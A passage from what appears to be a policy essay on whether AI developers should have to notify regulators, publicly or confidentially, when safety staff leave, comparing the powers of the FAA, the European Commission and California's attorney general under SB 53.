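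The rule would still miss many important departures. It would have covered the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 only if they led teams that tested for severe dangers. Extending the rule to all safety staff would cover so many routine moves that the regulator might stop reading the notices. A better rule would let any departing safety employee ask for an interview, without requiring the company to report every exit.

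### Public or confidential notice

Public notice works even if the regulator is slow or has few experts. Customers can ask who now approves releases, other safety staff can judge whether to speak up, and journalists can look for a pattern. But people choose their words carefully when investors and lawyers will read them, so public notice is a poor way to learn why someone left.

Confidential notice is better than public disclosure for learning why a safety head left. The safety head can describe an unpublished test result to an official without helping attackers or rivals, and can admit to being unsure. The official can then compare the account with the company's records. But outsiders can't tell whether the official acted on it, and officials may act too slowly, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did despite knowing a great deal about its poor risk management.

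Confidential notice is also much more useful to a regulator that has the power to act. The FAA can stop an airline from flying, so a private notice of a vacant safety post may be enough. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or order its withdrawal, and an exit interview could help it decide whether to investigate. California's attorney general can seek fines for violations of SB 53, but the law does not let any official block a release. Until American regulators have more power over AI developers, public disclosure would probably do more good in the United States than confidential notice, even though it would reveal less about why people leave.
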